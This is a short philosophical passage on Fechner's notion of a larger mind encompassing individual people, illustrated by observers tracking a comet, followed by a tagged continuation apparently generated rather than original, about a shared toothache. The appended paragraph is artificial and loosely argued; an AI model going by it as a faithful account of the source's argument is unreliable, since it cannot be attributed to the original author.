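Being part of a larger mind could also create new value. If people on different continents each watched a comet for an evening, a mind that included them all might see the comet's whole path, which none of them could. The discovery would belong to the larger mind, and each person would enjoy the evening just as much without it. Someone who knew about the discovery might enjoy having contributed to it, but if people were as unaware of the larger mind as Fechner supposed, they wouldn't have that pleasure.

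Being part of a larger mind could even strengthen a woman's claim to help, provided she kept all her own experiences. If the larger mind felt her toothache too, a dentist who treated her would relieve them both.
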